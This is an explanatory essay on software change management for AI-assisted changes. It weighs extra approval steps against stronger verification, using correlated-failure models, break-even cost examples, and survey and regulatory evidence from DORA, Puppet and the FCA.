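# Do extra approval steps make AI-assisted changes safer? Added process compared with stronger verification

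## What is the difference between approving a change and verifying it?

A change is any alteration to a running system's code, configuration or data, or to an AI model inside it. Organisations that depend on software make changes constantly. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined a sample of financial firms that made over a million changes in 2019, about 35,000 per firm. Any change can break something that worked before, so most organisations practise change management, a set of rules on who may change what and which checks must come first.

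An AI-assisted change is one that an AI system wrote, partly wrote, advised on or carried out. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, observes that when changes cause problems, organisations often respond with more process and heavier approvals. Amazon reportedly did this for AI-assisted changes, though the company disputes that account.

An approval step is a point at which a change waits until a named person or body permits it. Verification is any activity, such as a test, a proof, a measurement or a close reading, that produces evidence about whether a change does what it should. People often approve and verify a change in one sitting, which can make it hard to tell afterwards how much verification took place.

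### One small change, from request to revert

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a theatre's website sometimes charges the booking fee twice when a customer reloads the payment page. An engineer describes the fault to Copilot, the coding agent from GitHub, where many teams store their code. The agent writes fifteen new lines and a test, then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the changes into the theatre's code.

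The test is a short program that loads the payment page twice and compares the booking fee with the expected one. It produces evidence but doesn't grant permission, although a team may add a rule that a failed test blocks the merge. On GitHub's default settings, a person must approve the run before the test starts, because the workflows that run tests may have access to secret tokens and permissions. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that this step delays test results, and introduces a setting that lets administrators skip it.

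The next step is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the proposed code before the team merges it. On GitHub, a reviewer can comment, request changes or approve. Suppose one colleague runs the new code on her own machine, reloads the payment page a few times, tries it with a gift voucher, and then approves the change. She has both verified and approved it. Another colleague is busy, so he reads only the title and approves the change without verifying it. The two approvals look the same in the record, so an investigator who counts approvals after an outage will count both.

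GitHub also separates assessment from approval for its AI reviewer. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), every Copilot review assesses whether the pull request is ready to approve, but that assessment does not count toward the approvals required to merge. If the team turns on an additional setting, Copilot can submit an approval that does count. The setting changes only whether Copilot's approval can count, so its review of the code may be no better or worse.

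In the theatre's case, Copilot also wrote the code, so the check may not be independent. A check is independent if its errors are unrelated to the author's errors and to those of other checks. Errors can be related through shared people, incentives, methods or information. For example, an agent that misread the engineer's description may write wrong code and then a test with the same mistake, and the test will pass. When two checks tend to miss the same faults in this way, their errors are correlated.

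A larger organisation might also send the change to a manager, who sees a form with a title, a date and a risk rating. A manager who looks at nothing else authorises the change without adding any evidence that it is safe.

The theatre then releases the change through a staged rollout, in which a small share of users get it first and the team widens the release only if measurements stay normal. The FCA describes one variety, the canary deployment, in which a tenth of the traffic might go to the new version at first. The team monitors the fees that customers pay, including customers who use the system in ways no tester imagined. If some customers still pay twice, the theatre has an escaped fault, which is a fault that passed every check and reached the running system. The team reverts the change, which means undoing it after the merge or release. The fault still escaped, but the staged rollout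 kept it from reaching nine in ten customers.

### What an approval is for

After an outage, people usually want an approval to find faults. To find them, the approver has to look at the change and be able to recognise what is wrong with it, and a test or measurement may find faults as well or better. Approvals also have other purposes, for which a test is a poor substitute.

One purpose of approval is to deter fraud. DORA describes segregation of duties as a common regulatory requirement that someone other than the author approve a change, so that no individual controls the process from end to end. NIST, the American standards institute, explains in its catalogue of security controls that this separation reduces the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion" (reproduced in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*), because a dishonest employee would need an accomplice.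 Aerospace Corporation's *CM-3(4)* gives a spaceflight example in which one engineer proposes a patch to flight software and another official must validate its security impact and approve it before anyone packages it for upload. More tests from the first engineer would not give the same protection, since a dishonest engineer could write tests that a malicious patch would pass.

Segregation of duties does less against honest mistakes than against fraud. A second person who signs without looking catches no faults, but still makes fraud riskier because the author of the change cannot be sure that nobody will look. NIST's stricter version, dual authorisation, partly addresses this weakness. The NIST text reposted in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* says that both people must have the skill to judge whether the change is correct, that both are accountable for it, and that organisations consider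 rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

AI authorship complicates the rule because it is no longer obvious who the author is. GitHub treats the person who asked for the code somewhat like its author. That person can approve the pull request, but GitHub does not count the approval toward the required number. Under the rule in GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, another reviewer must approve before the merge. The newer setting for AI approvals can reduce human review, because it lets a team count Copilot's approval toward the required number. If a repository requires only one approval, a human author could then merge code that no second human has read. An auditor might or might not accept that as segregation of duties.

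An approval can also make a named person responsible for accepting the risk, so everyone knows whom to ask if something goes wrong. It can coordinate teams so that two departments do not alter connected systems on the same night. Carleton University's *Change Advisory Board (CAB)* has managers approve the scheduling of changes, which is a different task from judging whether the code works. The FCA found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and suggested that many perform "flight control" rather than assurance. An approval can also settle a business question. The theatre's engineers can estimate how likely the new payment page is to fail during the Christmas sale, but somebody with authority has to decide whether earlier revenue justifies the risk. DORA criticises the use of outside boards to check individual changes, but keeps a role for them in coordination and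 in business decisions like this one.

### How formal approval became common

In the 1980s the British government's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency began writing standard practices for running computer services, because government agencies and contractors were each inventing their own. The result was the IT Infrastructure Library, or ITIL, whose first version appeared from 1989 and grew to more than 30 volumes. ITIL had roots in the mainframe era. Packt's *Delving into the origins of many service management aspects* recounts a 2004 gathering where original ITIL authors spoke of the influence of an IBM architecture from the early 1980s.

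ITIL popularised the change advisory board (CAB), a committee outside the team making a change that reviews and authorises it. Advisera's *Change Advisory Board in ITIL* lists typical agenda items as the minutes of the last meeting, requests for change, the resources involved and the order of priority. A CAB meeting produces new evidence only if someone has examined the change itself while assessing the request. Advisera adds that ISO/IEC 20000, a standard for service management, does not mention the board. Forrester's *Ringing Down The Curtain On Change Management Theater*, by an analyst with long experience of these meetings, compares them at their worst to a medieval court hearing petitions.

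Only some changes go before a board. In the categories the FCA uses, a standard change is common, low-risk and authorised in advance. A major change usually needs approval from management and the change advisory board (CAB), and an emergency change follows a faster route.

Financial-control law gave companies a second reason to keep formal approvals. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a run of accounting scandals, made listed companies responsible for the internal controls behind their accounts and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee their auditors. When regulators approved the board's standard on audits of these controls, the board's chairman said in PCAOB (2004) that auditors had until then "merely considered" internal controls and would now have to test them in detail. The current standard, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, requires controls to give reasonable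 assurance that a company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. Programs now perform many of these controls. An auditor may rely on last year's test of an automated control if the control has not changed and the company's general controls over program changes are effective.

That passage does not require a committee or a signature on every change. But an auditor who must test whether a company controls its program changes can easily sample some changes and check each for a recorded approval, which probably did much to make sign-offs routine.

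European law lists approval and verification as separate duties. The regulation on digital resilience in finance, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 9.4(e)*, requires firms to ensure that changes are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified". The detailed European Union rules require firms to verify that a change meets security requirements and to keep those who approve changes independent of those who request or implement them. They also provide for approving emergency changes after implementation, which is too late to keep a fault out of the running system but can still establish who is responsible and prompt a revert. NIST connects the two duties by basing approval on evidence. Under the control in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, an organisation approves or rejects a change "with explicit consideration for security and privacy impact analyses".

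### The comparison to make

For a fixed amount of effort, does another approval lower expected harm more than another piece of evidence does? For a single possible fault, the expected harm of a change is a product of three terms:

expected harm = (chance that the change contains the fault) × (chance that the fault escapes) × (loss if it does)

An approval can affect each term. An author who expects a critical reader may take more care, the approver may spot the fault, and a coordinator may move the release to a quiet morning when the people who can repair it are at work. Tests and reviews mainly affect the second term, while monitoring with a quick revert affects the third.

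"Fixed effort" has to include all the governance overhead, which is the time, labour and delay that approval and documentation duties add to a change, and not only the minutes spent signing. Delay can also increase the batch size, the amount of altered material that a team releases at once, because work piles up while it waits. Verification takes effort too, since somebody must write the tests, maintain them and investigate false alarms. If the theatre can spare one hour of a senior engineer's time, the useful comparison is between spending it on a second sign-off and spending it testing the payment page with expired cards and slow connections.

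Neither approval nor verification works alone. An approver who would sign any form can't stop a harmful change, and neither can a failed test that nobody reads. Evidence reduces harm when it can change a decision, and someone must have the authority to make that decision. In high-stakes fields, that person may receive the evidence as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The dispute is whether an organisation that already has someone who can reject a change gains more from adding a second approver or from giving the first one more evidence.

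### What the outcome measures leave out

Researchers can't observe expected harm directly, so they use indirect measures. The most common is the change fail rate, the share of changes that cause a failure needing repair or reversal. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, defines it as the proportion of deployments (releases to the running system) that require immediate intervention. The rate therefore leaves out a fault that miscalculates fees unnoticed for a year, and it counts a five-minute failure the same as a two-day one.

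The change fail rate also depends on batch size, because it is counted per deployment. Suppose each of 100 changes has an independent 2% chance of causing a failure. A team that releases them one at a time can expect a change fail rate of 2%. If the team releases the same changes in ten batches of ten, it can expect about 18%, because a single bad change makes the whole deployment count as a failure. The code is no worse in the second case. So if approval boards lead teams to release in bigger batches, part of any rise in their change fail rate will come from the batch size alone.

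*A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the change fail rate did not correlate significantly with DORA's other three measures of performance in its first study, in 2014. In 2024 the researchers added a companion measure, the deployment rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and follow an incident in production. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, recommends watching rework as an early warning in AI-assisted development. The rework rate misses faults that a team repairs during planned work.

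Reverts are easy to count from version-control records, but the count is an imperfect measure of faulty changes. Teams often fix a fault with another change instead of reverting, and they sometimes revert sound code because a customer disliked it or business plans changed. A high count can also mean that a team monitors its changes well and reverts at the first sign of trouble.

Incidents, meaning unplanned interruptions to a service or drops in its quality, are a more direct measure of harm, but they vary greatly in severity. At the firms the FCA reviewed, 14% of the incidents caused by changes affected customers. Incidents can also be hard to attribute to a particular change. In the same review, emergency changes led to new incidents slightly less often than other changes did, but the FCA notes that an incident may already have been open for the problem the emergency change was meant to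 fix. Any further damage could then be recorded under that incident and not counted as a new one.

Studies of code review often count the faults that reviewers find. This count leaves out the faults they miss, and it may be higher simply because the code is worse. Experimenters can avoid these problems by planting known faults, though this makes the review somewhat less realistic.

Delay is the simplest quantity to measure. Harvey defines change lead time as the time from committing a change to version control until it runs in production. This excludes any wait for permission to begin the work and the labour of preparing and attending meetings. Lead time also doesn't distinguish a cosmetic change that can wait a week with little harm from a security patch whose week-long wait leaves the system open to attack.

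## How much can one more check reduce the risk?

A second check of the same kind finds fewer of the remaining faults than multiplying miss rates predicts, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of the faults in the changes she reads. Multiplication gives 16% for the faults that two such reviewers would both miss (0.4 × 0.4) and 6.4% for three, but these figures are correct only if every fault is equally hard to find. Most readers will notice a misspelt button label, while very few will notice that two payments collide if they arrive in the same millisecond.

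In an invented example, a company makes 1,000 changes a year, and 50 of them contain a fault. Twenty-five faults are of kind A, slips visible in the code, such as a wrong variable name. The other 25 are of kind B, such as timing errors, which show mainly when the program runs. A reviewer misses 10% of the A faults and 70% of the B faults, so on average 2.5 A faults and 17.5 B faults get past review each year, or 20 in all. The result depends heavily on some of these assumed numbers.

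### Two similar checks

The company adds a second reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses, who reads every change without talking to the first. The chance that both miss a fault is 1% for an A fault (0.1 × 0.1) and 49% for a B fault (0.7 × 0.7). On average, 0.25 A faults and 12.25 B faults now escape, or 12.5 in all. Multiplying the reviewers' average miss rates would have given an estimate of 8.

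The general formula takes two steps. Let t be the probability that a check misses a particular fault, which varies from fault to fault. Two similar checks both miss that fault with probability t², so their joint miss rate over all faults is the average of t², written E[t²]. The variance of t measures how much the faults differ in difficulty, and its definition is E[t²] − E[t]². Rearranging gives:

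chance that both checks miss a fault = E[t]² + Var(t)

The first term is the result of simple multiplication. Adding the variance corrects it, and because a variance is never negative, the correction never lowers the joint miss rate. In the example, the average of t is 0.4, and the value of t for each kind of fault is 0.3 away from that average, so the variance is 0.09. The joint miss rate is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, or 12.5 faults out of 50.

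The second reviewer is as good as the first but has a harder job, because seven in eight of the 20 faults that get past the first reviewer are of kind B. The second reviewer misses 62.5% of those 20 faults, leaving 12.5. A third reviewer sees almost only B faults and misses 69% of the remaining faults, leaving 8.6.

The formula comes from Eckhardt and Lee's *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), which studied systems in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote on the output. For any given input, some share of programmers would write a program that fails. Eckhardt and Lee proved that two programs fail independently only if that share is the same for practically every input. Keeping the teams apart therefore doesn't guarantee independent failures, because they can still make mistakes on the same hard inputs. AI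 coding agents also make mistakes on the same inputs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), at least two of the agents' programs failed together about 3.7 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Multiplying can produce a far larger error than in the example if the difficulty is concentrated in rare cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented case with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. The average program fails on 0.58% of uses. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs gives about 0.003% for the share of uses on which both fail, but the correct figure is 0.37%, more than a hundred times higher. A company that multiplied the miss rates of its two approval steps to estimate its remaining risk could understate that risk by a similar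 factor.

A second check adds nothing if it always misses the same faults as the first. If every reviewer always caught the same 30 faults and missed the same 20, the variance would be 0.24 and the joint miss rate 0.4, the same as for one reviewer. Rerunning the same test on unchanged code comes close to this. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) hypothesizes that AI code review has a similar problem when a model from the same family wrote the code and the reviewer has no separate specification to compare it with.

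### Two different checks

Now suppose the company keeps its one reviewer and adds a test with the opposite weaknesses, which misses 70% of A faults and 10% of B faults. Alone, the test would let 20 faults escape, the same number as the reviewer. Together they miss 7% of each kind, so only 3.5 faults escape. To do better with similar reviewers alone, the company would need six, because five would let 4.2 faults through.

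If t₁ is the reviewer's chance of missing a fault and t₂ is the test's, the formula becomes:

chance that both checks miss a fault = E[t₁]E[t₂] + Cov(t₁, t₂)

The covariance is positive if faults that are hard for one check to find tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the example it is −0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write by different methods, and showed that such programs could in theory do better than programs that fail independently. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) then applied both formulas to checks on a single program.

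They also proved a result that does not require a negative covariance. If two kinds of check work equally well when repeated, using one of each works better than repeating either, unless their weaknesses are identical. When their weaknesses differ, the average of (t₁ − t₂)² is positive. Expanding the square shows that E[t₁t₂], the joint miss rate of the mixed pair, is then lower than the average of E[t₁²] and E[t₂²], the joint miss rates of the two repeated pairs. The mixed pair therefore beats the worse repeated pair, but it may not beat the better one if one kind of check is much stronger than the other.

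Littlewood and colleagues applied the model to data from an experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters trained one group of computer science students to check code and another to test it, then gave both groups two simulated programs, each containing eight faults of types that real signalling contractors had made. The analysis covered 27 code checkers and 36 testers. Some faults were much harder for one group than for the other. For example, 94% of testers but only 15% of checkers missed one fault, while 81% of checkers and 28% of testers missed another. From the miss rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated that two code checks would leave 24.4% of faults undetected, two tests would leave 30.6%, and one of each would leave 18.9%.

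The mixed pair left the fewest faults, but its advantage was smaller than in the invented example. It left about a quarter fewer faults than two code checks did, whereas the example's reviewer and test leave 72% fewer than two reviewers. The invented test has weaknesses exactly opposite to the reviewer's, while real checks share more weaknesses. However, the experimenters chose only faults that either method could in principle find, which excluded the cases in which a different method helps most. The percentages for pairs were also calculated from individual results, since nobody observed two people checking the same program in turn.

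Adding a different AI model as a reviewer may catch more errors, but it may also miss some of the same ones as the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model together found 64 of 150 known errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 85. Both pairs found fewer errors than independent reviewers with the same individual success rates would have, so the reviews in each pair tended to miss the same errors. The results in *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) are less encouraging. When Claude Haiku 4.5's findings were combined with those of one other model, the two had mostly detected the same bugs. None of the five models in the study found anything in 19 of 150 code samples.

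The author's weaknesses matter as well as the checker's. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the covariance formula to an AI system that writes code and another that verifies it. He proposes measuring their dependence by dividing the verifier's miss rate on the author's own faults by its miss rate on faults from an independent source. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. Suppose the author in the example were an AI that produced 10 A faults and 40 B faults because it was good at avoiding visible slips. The reviewer would then miss 29 of the 50, or 58%, compared with 40% on the even mix, and the ratio would be 1.45. The reviewer's skill is unchanged, but more of the author's faults are the kind she is bad at finding. Ghanem also hypothesizes that AI systems for building, defending and attacking software fail together when they share training data and other origins, but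 he presents this as untested.

### If reviewers rely on each other

Both formulas hold only if adding a check doesn't make the existing one worse. A reviewer who knows that a colleague will also read the change may be less careful. Suppose each reviewer misses 25% of A faults and 85% of B faults. Together they let 19.6 faults through, compared with 20 for one careful reviewer, so the second reviewer adds almost nothing. If their miss rates rose by another two percentage points, to 27% and 87%, 20.7 faults would escape and the company would have been safer with one reviewer.

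Researchers on nuclear security have debated the same problem. After September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear plants, and Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three reasons: a shared cause may defeat all the guards at once, guards may leave the work to one another ("social shirking"), and managers who feel safer may take more risks. His simulation of a simple security system supported two of the three. A reply to Sagan, *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, points out that these arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, and that adding guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Likewise, whether a second reviewer helps depends on how much people's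 effort drops when one is added, which has to be measured.

A reviewer may also read less carefully after seeing that a test has passed. If the reviewer is as careless as the two reviewers above, 6.5 faults escape instead of 3.5. That is still 13.5 fewer than the original 20, because the test's miss rate doesn't depend on what the reviewer does.

### What an added check has to save

An extra check is worth its cost if the losses it prevents exceed what the company spends on it. Counting only the faults it stops, the rule is:

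an added check pays if the loss per escaped fault is more than c / (p × d)

Here c is the cost of the check per change, p is the chance that a change is faulty, and d is the fall in the share of faults that escape. Suppose each added check costs $150 per change in labour and delay, or $150,000 a year. The second reviewer reduces the share of faults that escape from 0.40 to 0.25, so d is 0.15. With p at 0.05, the company breaks even if an escaped fault costs $150 / (0.05 × 0.15) = $20,000.

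| Checks in place | Faults that escape per year | Escapes that the last check prevents | Loss per fault at which the last check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | – | – |
| Two reviewers | 12.5 | 7.5 | $20,000 |
| Three reviewers | 8.6 | 3.9 | about $38,500 |
| One reviewer and the different test | 3.5 | 16.5 | about $9,100 |
| Two reviewers who rely on each other | 19.6 | 0.4 | $400,000 |

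If a typical escaped fault costs the company $15,000, the test is worth adding but the second reviewer is not. At $50,000, all the added checks are worthwhile except the reviewers who rely on each other. For the theatre whose website charged the booking fee twice, an escaped fault might mean some refunds and an apologetic email, so none of these checks would be worthwhile on every change.

The value of a check also depends on which checks are already there. Once the company has the reviewer and the test, a second reviewer would reduce the escapes only from 3.5 to 1.4, and would be worth the money only if a fault cost more than about $71,000. An organisation that added a second sign-off years ago and has since built good tests could therefore find that the sign-off no longer catches enough faults to justify its cost. It might still keep the sign-off to deter fraud, which the calculation leaves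 out.

The break-even loss falls if the company can tell in advance which changes are risky. Suppose one-tenth of the changes contain half of the faults, in the same mix of A and B. A second reviewer for those 100 changes costs $15,000 and prevents 3.75 escapes, so the extra review saves money if an escaped fault costs more than $4,000. This is a good reason to reserve extra review for risky changes, provided that someone can identify them at low cost.

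The $150 does not include the cost of false alarms. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, the second AI reviewer added false alarms but found few extra bugs. If the test in the example wrongly flagged one in ten of the 950 sound changes, and each false alarm took $300 of an engineer's time, the cost would rise by $28,500 and the break-even loss would rise from about $9,100 to about $10,800. A check with more false alarms could cost much more, especially if engineers began to ignore its warnings.

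### How waiting leads to larger releases

Approval steps can also make releases larger, an effect that is hard to include in a price per change. This happens when permission comes at intervals. A team that finishes two changes a day can release them one at a time if it needs no outside permission. If a board that meets only on Thursdays has to approve them, ten changes will be ready by each meeting, and the team will probably release them together. The batch size is then the number of changes finished per day times the number of working days between meetings. If every change instead waits three days and then goes out by itself, releases happen later but are no bigger. Paperwork can also increase batch size. If a request form takes an hour whatever the size of the change, an engineer saves four hours by putting five changes on one form.

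Larger batches raise the change fail rate even if the code is no worse, and they may also cause extra faults because changes can interfere with each other. Ten changes form 45 pairs, and in a single release all 45 may run together for the first time in front of customers. If the team releases the changes one by one, the same pairs end up running together, but engineers can test each new change on a system that already contains the earlier ones. Waiting can also make evidence out of date. A test that passed on Monday may be of little use to the board on Thursday if colleagues have since changed the surrounding code.

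Large batches also make a failure harder to recover from. If a release with one change fails, the team knows what to revert, but if a release with ten changes fails, engineers can either revert them all, including nine that may be sound, or look for the faulty one while customers wait.

These effects would have to be fairly large to cancel the benefit of a careful second reviewer. She reduces the escapes from 20 to 12.5, so the expected harm would return to its original level if larger batches made each escaped fault 60% more harmful, or raised the number of faulty changes by 60%, from 50 to 80. A rise of about 26% in both would have the same effect. For the two reviewers who rely on each other, a rise of 2% in either would be enough. Smaller batches are not always safer. If an engineer releases software by typing commands by hand, each release is another chance to mistype one, so fewer releases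 may mean fewer mistakes. Tests can also cause batching if the full set takes all night to run. Data from companies is needed to measure how much batches grow in practice and how much harm that does.

### When the second reviewer would be the better choice

The different test beats the second reviewer in the example largely because half of the faults are hard for reviewers to find. The second reviewer does better when there are more than seven A faults for every B fault. With 45 A faults and 5 B faults, for example, two reviewers would let 2.9 faults through, and one reviewer with the test would let 3.5 through. Littlewood and colleagues found a similar reversal in the railway data. Code checkers missed 70% of the faults that involved one feature of the track layout, while testers missed only 29%. Such faults made up a quarter of all faults in the experiment. If they had made up half, two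 tests would have left 19.2% of all faults undetected, and one test with one code check would have left 19.4%.

The harm done by each kind of fault matters in the same way. If A and B faults are equally common but an A fault does more than seven times as much harm as a B fault, the second reviewer prevents more harm than the test, even though she stops fewer faults. Differences of this size are plausible, since some faults hardly ever cause a failure. In their 2001 survey, Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults found would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

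A weak test would also stop fewer faults than the second reviewer. A test that caught every A fault but missed three-quarters of the B faults would leave 13.1 faults, slightly more than two reviewers do, because it would be best at catching the faults the reviewer already catches well. An AI agent that writes both the code and its tests may well produce such a test. If the stronger test cost $330 per change and the second reviewer $150, both would break even at a loss of $20,000 per fault. At higher losses, the test could still be the better choice because it stops more than twice as many faults. If a fault costs $50,000, the company should prefer the test as long as it costs less than $600 per change.

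An organisation can estimate its miss rates by planting known faults in trial changes and recording which ones each check misses. The same fault rarely turns up twice in real work, so Littlewood and colleagues suggest sorting faults into classes and measuring the miss rate for each class. In the railway data, this shortcut worked well for one code check and one test, giving 18.8% of faults undetected where the full calculation gave 18.9%. For two code checks it gave 20.7% where the full calculation gave 24.4%, because faults within a class still differed in difficulty. The worked example also underestimates the number of missed faults, because it treats all B faults as equally hard. If B faults varied in difficulty but had the same average miss rate, more than 12.5 would get past the two reviewers.

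## What have studies of change approval in companies found?

Companies that require outside approval for changes tend to release software more slowly, and the main surveys have found no sign that their changes fail less often. But these studies compare different companies at one time, and companies with approval boards often differ from those without in size, age of systems and record of outages. Any of those differences could affect how often changes fail. Most of the data were also collected before AI agents wrote much code. A weekly approval meeting would delay an AI-written change as much as any other, but the failure rates in this section may not apply to AI-written changes.

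### The surveys behind the case against boards

DORA's findings on approval begin with Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which drew on more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was not truly random, and 57% of respondents said they were adopting or had adopted DevOps, a set of practices that brings together the people who write software and the people who run it. Companies that required external approval, such as from a change advisory board, deployed less often and had longer lead times. Their restore times were no different, and external approval had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". Jez Humble, a co-author, wrote in Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is Here!* (2014) that it did "almost nothing to improve stability". Teams that relied on peer review performed better.

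The finding on failed changes is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers found no practice that correlated strongly with the change fail rate. Automated testing correlated with shorter lead times but not with fewer failed changes. If the survey could not detect a benefit from automated tests, it could easily have missed a modest benefit from approval.

*Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim's book on the same research programme, again found no correlation between external approval and the change fail rate. This time, though, external approval was correlated with slower recovery from failures as well as slower delivery. The book concludes that such approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". This conclusion must rest on the slower delivery and recovery, since the fail rate was no different.

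DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), which had almost 1,000 respondents, measured two features of approval separately. Some of the survey statements, listed in DORA's *Survey Questions*, describe formal approval, in which a senior manager must approve all significant changes or an external body must approve changes before they reach the running system. Others describe a clear process, in which respondents know every step from "submitted" to "accepted" and are confident of getting changes through promptly.

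The researchers then sorted respondents into elite, high, medium and low performers, using deployment frequency, lead time, time to restore service and change fail rate. Respondents whose organisations had formal approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, while those with a clear process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with lower change fail rates. They also report that the data supported their hypothesis that more approvals slow the process, lead to larger and less frequent releases, and so raise the change fail rate, but their chapter on change management does not give the size of the effect.

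One sentence in that chapter is probably a mistake. The researchers write that their earlier work found heavyweight approval to be "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that companies with more approval had fewer failures. But the 2014 report they cite found almost no relationship, and in the next paragraph they describe the absence of a link to lower fail rates as consistent with earlier research. The sentence is therefore not good evidence that approvals either reduce or increase failures.

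### What the 2.6 figure leaves open

Low performers made up only 12% of the 2019 sample. Assuming that half of the respondents had formal approval, about 17% of that half were low performers, compared with about 7% of the other half.

Low performers were also defined partly by how slow they were. They deployed between once a month and once every six months, and took one to six months to get finished code into the running system. A board that meets once a month could make a team that slow without affecting the quality of its code. But low performers also reported that 46–60% of their changes failed, compared with 0–15% in each of the other three groups. The 2.6 figure combines speed and stability, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

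Those percentages also show how coarse the measure is. If respondents chose from bands about 15 points wide, a company whose board cut its failure rate from 8% to 4% would have stayed in the same band. Respondents were estimating the rate for their main application, and a company with a formal process may count its failures more carefully than one without. A board's benefit could therefore be too small for the survey to detect and still be worth having. At a bank that makes 35,000 changes a year, lowering the failure rate by one percentage point would prevent 350 failures.

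The direction of cause is also uncertain. Companies tend to add approvals after failures, which would link approvals to poor performance even if they did no harm, and could hide a benefit. Suppose a company's change fail rate rises from 10% to 20%, and it sets up an approval board that brings the rate down to 15%. In a survey taken afterwards, the company would have a board and a higher failure rate than a similar company whose rate had stayed at 10%.

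In the 2019 data, organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones. DORA attributes this mainly to heavyweight controls and to systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Large organisations tend to have both, so researchers could blame a company's approval board for failures caused by these closely linked parts.

The finding about clear processes has a simpler problem, which is that the survey question partly measures speed, and speed is also part of the definition of an elite performer. A respondent whose team releases code every day will naturally agree that changes get through "in a timely manner". Explaining the existing process better takes little effort, though, so it would be reasonable even on weaker evidence.

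### Surveys by other researchers

Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, a survey of more than 2,400 people, looked at formal approval and automation together. Formal approval meant a committee, several levels of management, fixed change windows, and a rule that whoever requests a change cannot carry it out. Companies with a lot of automation and little formal approval scored best on a combined measure of deployment frequency and change failures. Companies with a lot of both scored low and had a lower change success rate.

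Companies with little formal approval and little automation did fairly well. Automation cannot explain this, but company size might. Of the respondents in this group, 57% worked at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. In the group with a lot of formal approval and little automation, 40% worked at companies with more than 5,000. Small companies may have less complicated systems to break.

The survey also found that companies with high levels of formal approval were nine times more likely to have an inefficient process. This is partly true by definition, because companies score higher on efficiency if they require only one approval. Respondents at companies with a lot of both approval and automation were the most confident that their process worked, for example that it reduced risk. Yet they also reported that approvers commonly rubber-stamped changes and that teams bypassed the process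 without consequences, so a company's confidence in its approval process is poor evidence that the process works.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a separate survey that found no relationship between sending every change to a board and either availability or the change failure rate. The survey did find a strong correlation between effective change management and availability, but people whose systems rarely go down may rate their process as effective for that reason. Forrester also argues that DORA's research does not show that companies could do without a change process, because it compares central approval with local approval.

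Some earlier research was more favourable to formal controls. IT Process Institute's *IT Controls Performance Study* examined 98 organisations and 63 controls from COBIT, a widely used framework for governing IT. Organisations that used 21 "foundational" controls had a change success rate 12% to 26% higher than the others. The institute's *Change Configuration and Release Performance Study* found that defined roles, separation of duties and restricted access to running systems together predicted better performance. These studies are also correlational, and they assess controls in groups, so they don't show whether an approval board itself helps.

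Kim (2007), in *A Checklist for Process Improvement Metrics that Matter*, found that high performers, unlike weaker ones, monitored their systems for unauthorised changes and set consequences for people who made such changes on purpose. Gene Kim later co-wrote both the 2014 report and *Accelerate*. Their findings don't necessarily contradict his earlier ones, because a company can forbid unauthorised changes and still let a teammate authorise them. The two bodies of research could both be right if companies benefit from knowing about every change and controlling who can make it, but gain little from sending it to a committee outside the team.

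The publishers on each side also had commercial interests. The IT Process Institute marketed benchmarks of IT controls, and Puppet Labs sold automation software.

### A million changes at British financial firms

The FCA's 2021 review has better data on failures than the surveys, because the regulator asked firms for figures from their own change and incident records. It collected 18 measures from 23 firms: eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers. Four more firms supplied their full logs. The FCA then scored each firm on the number, severity and duration of the incidents its changes caused, and on whether customers noticed them. It also looked for traits that the better-performing firms shared.

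| Type of change in 2019 | Number | Share causing an incident | Usual approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | nearly 68,000 | 3.8% | management and a change advisory board |
| Emergency | over 33,000 | 1.5% | a faster version of the normal process |
| All types | over 1 million | 1.6% | varies with the type |

The rates are approximate. The FCA puts the total number of incidents at just over 13,767 in one passage and nearly 20,000 in another.

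Major changes received the most scrutiny and failed most often, but the scrutiny probably did not cause the failures. Firms class a change as major because they consider it high-risk or high-impact, and firms at the FCA's workshops said major changes failed more often because they were complex and hard to split into smaller parts. These figures don't show how often the same changes would have failed without a board. The rate might have been 3.8%, or 6%. Finding out would require comparing similar major changes that did and did not go before a board.

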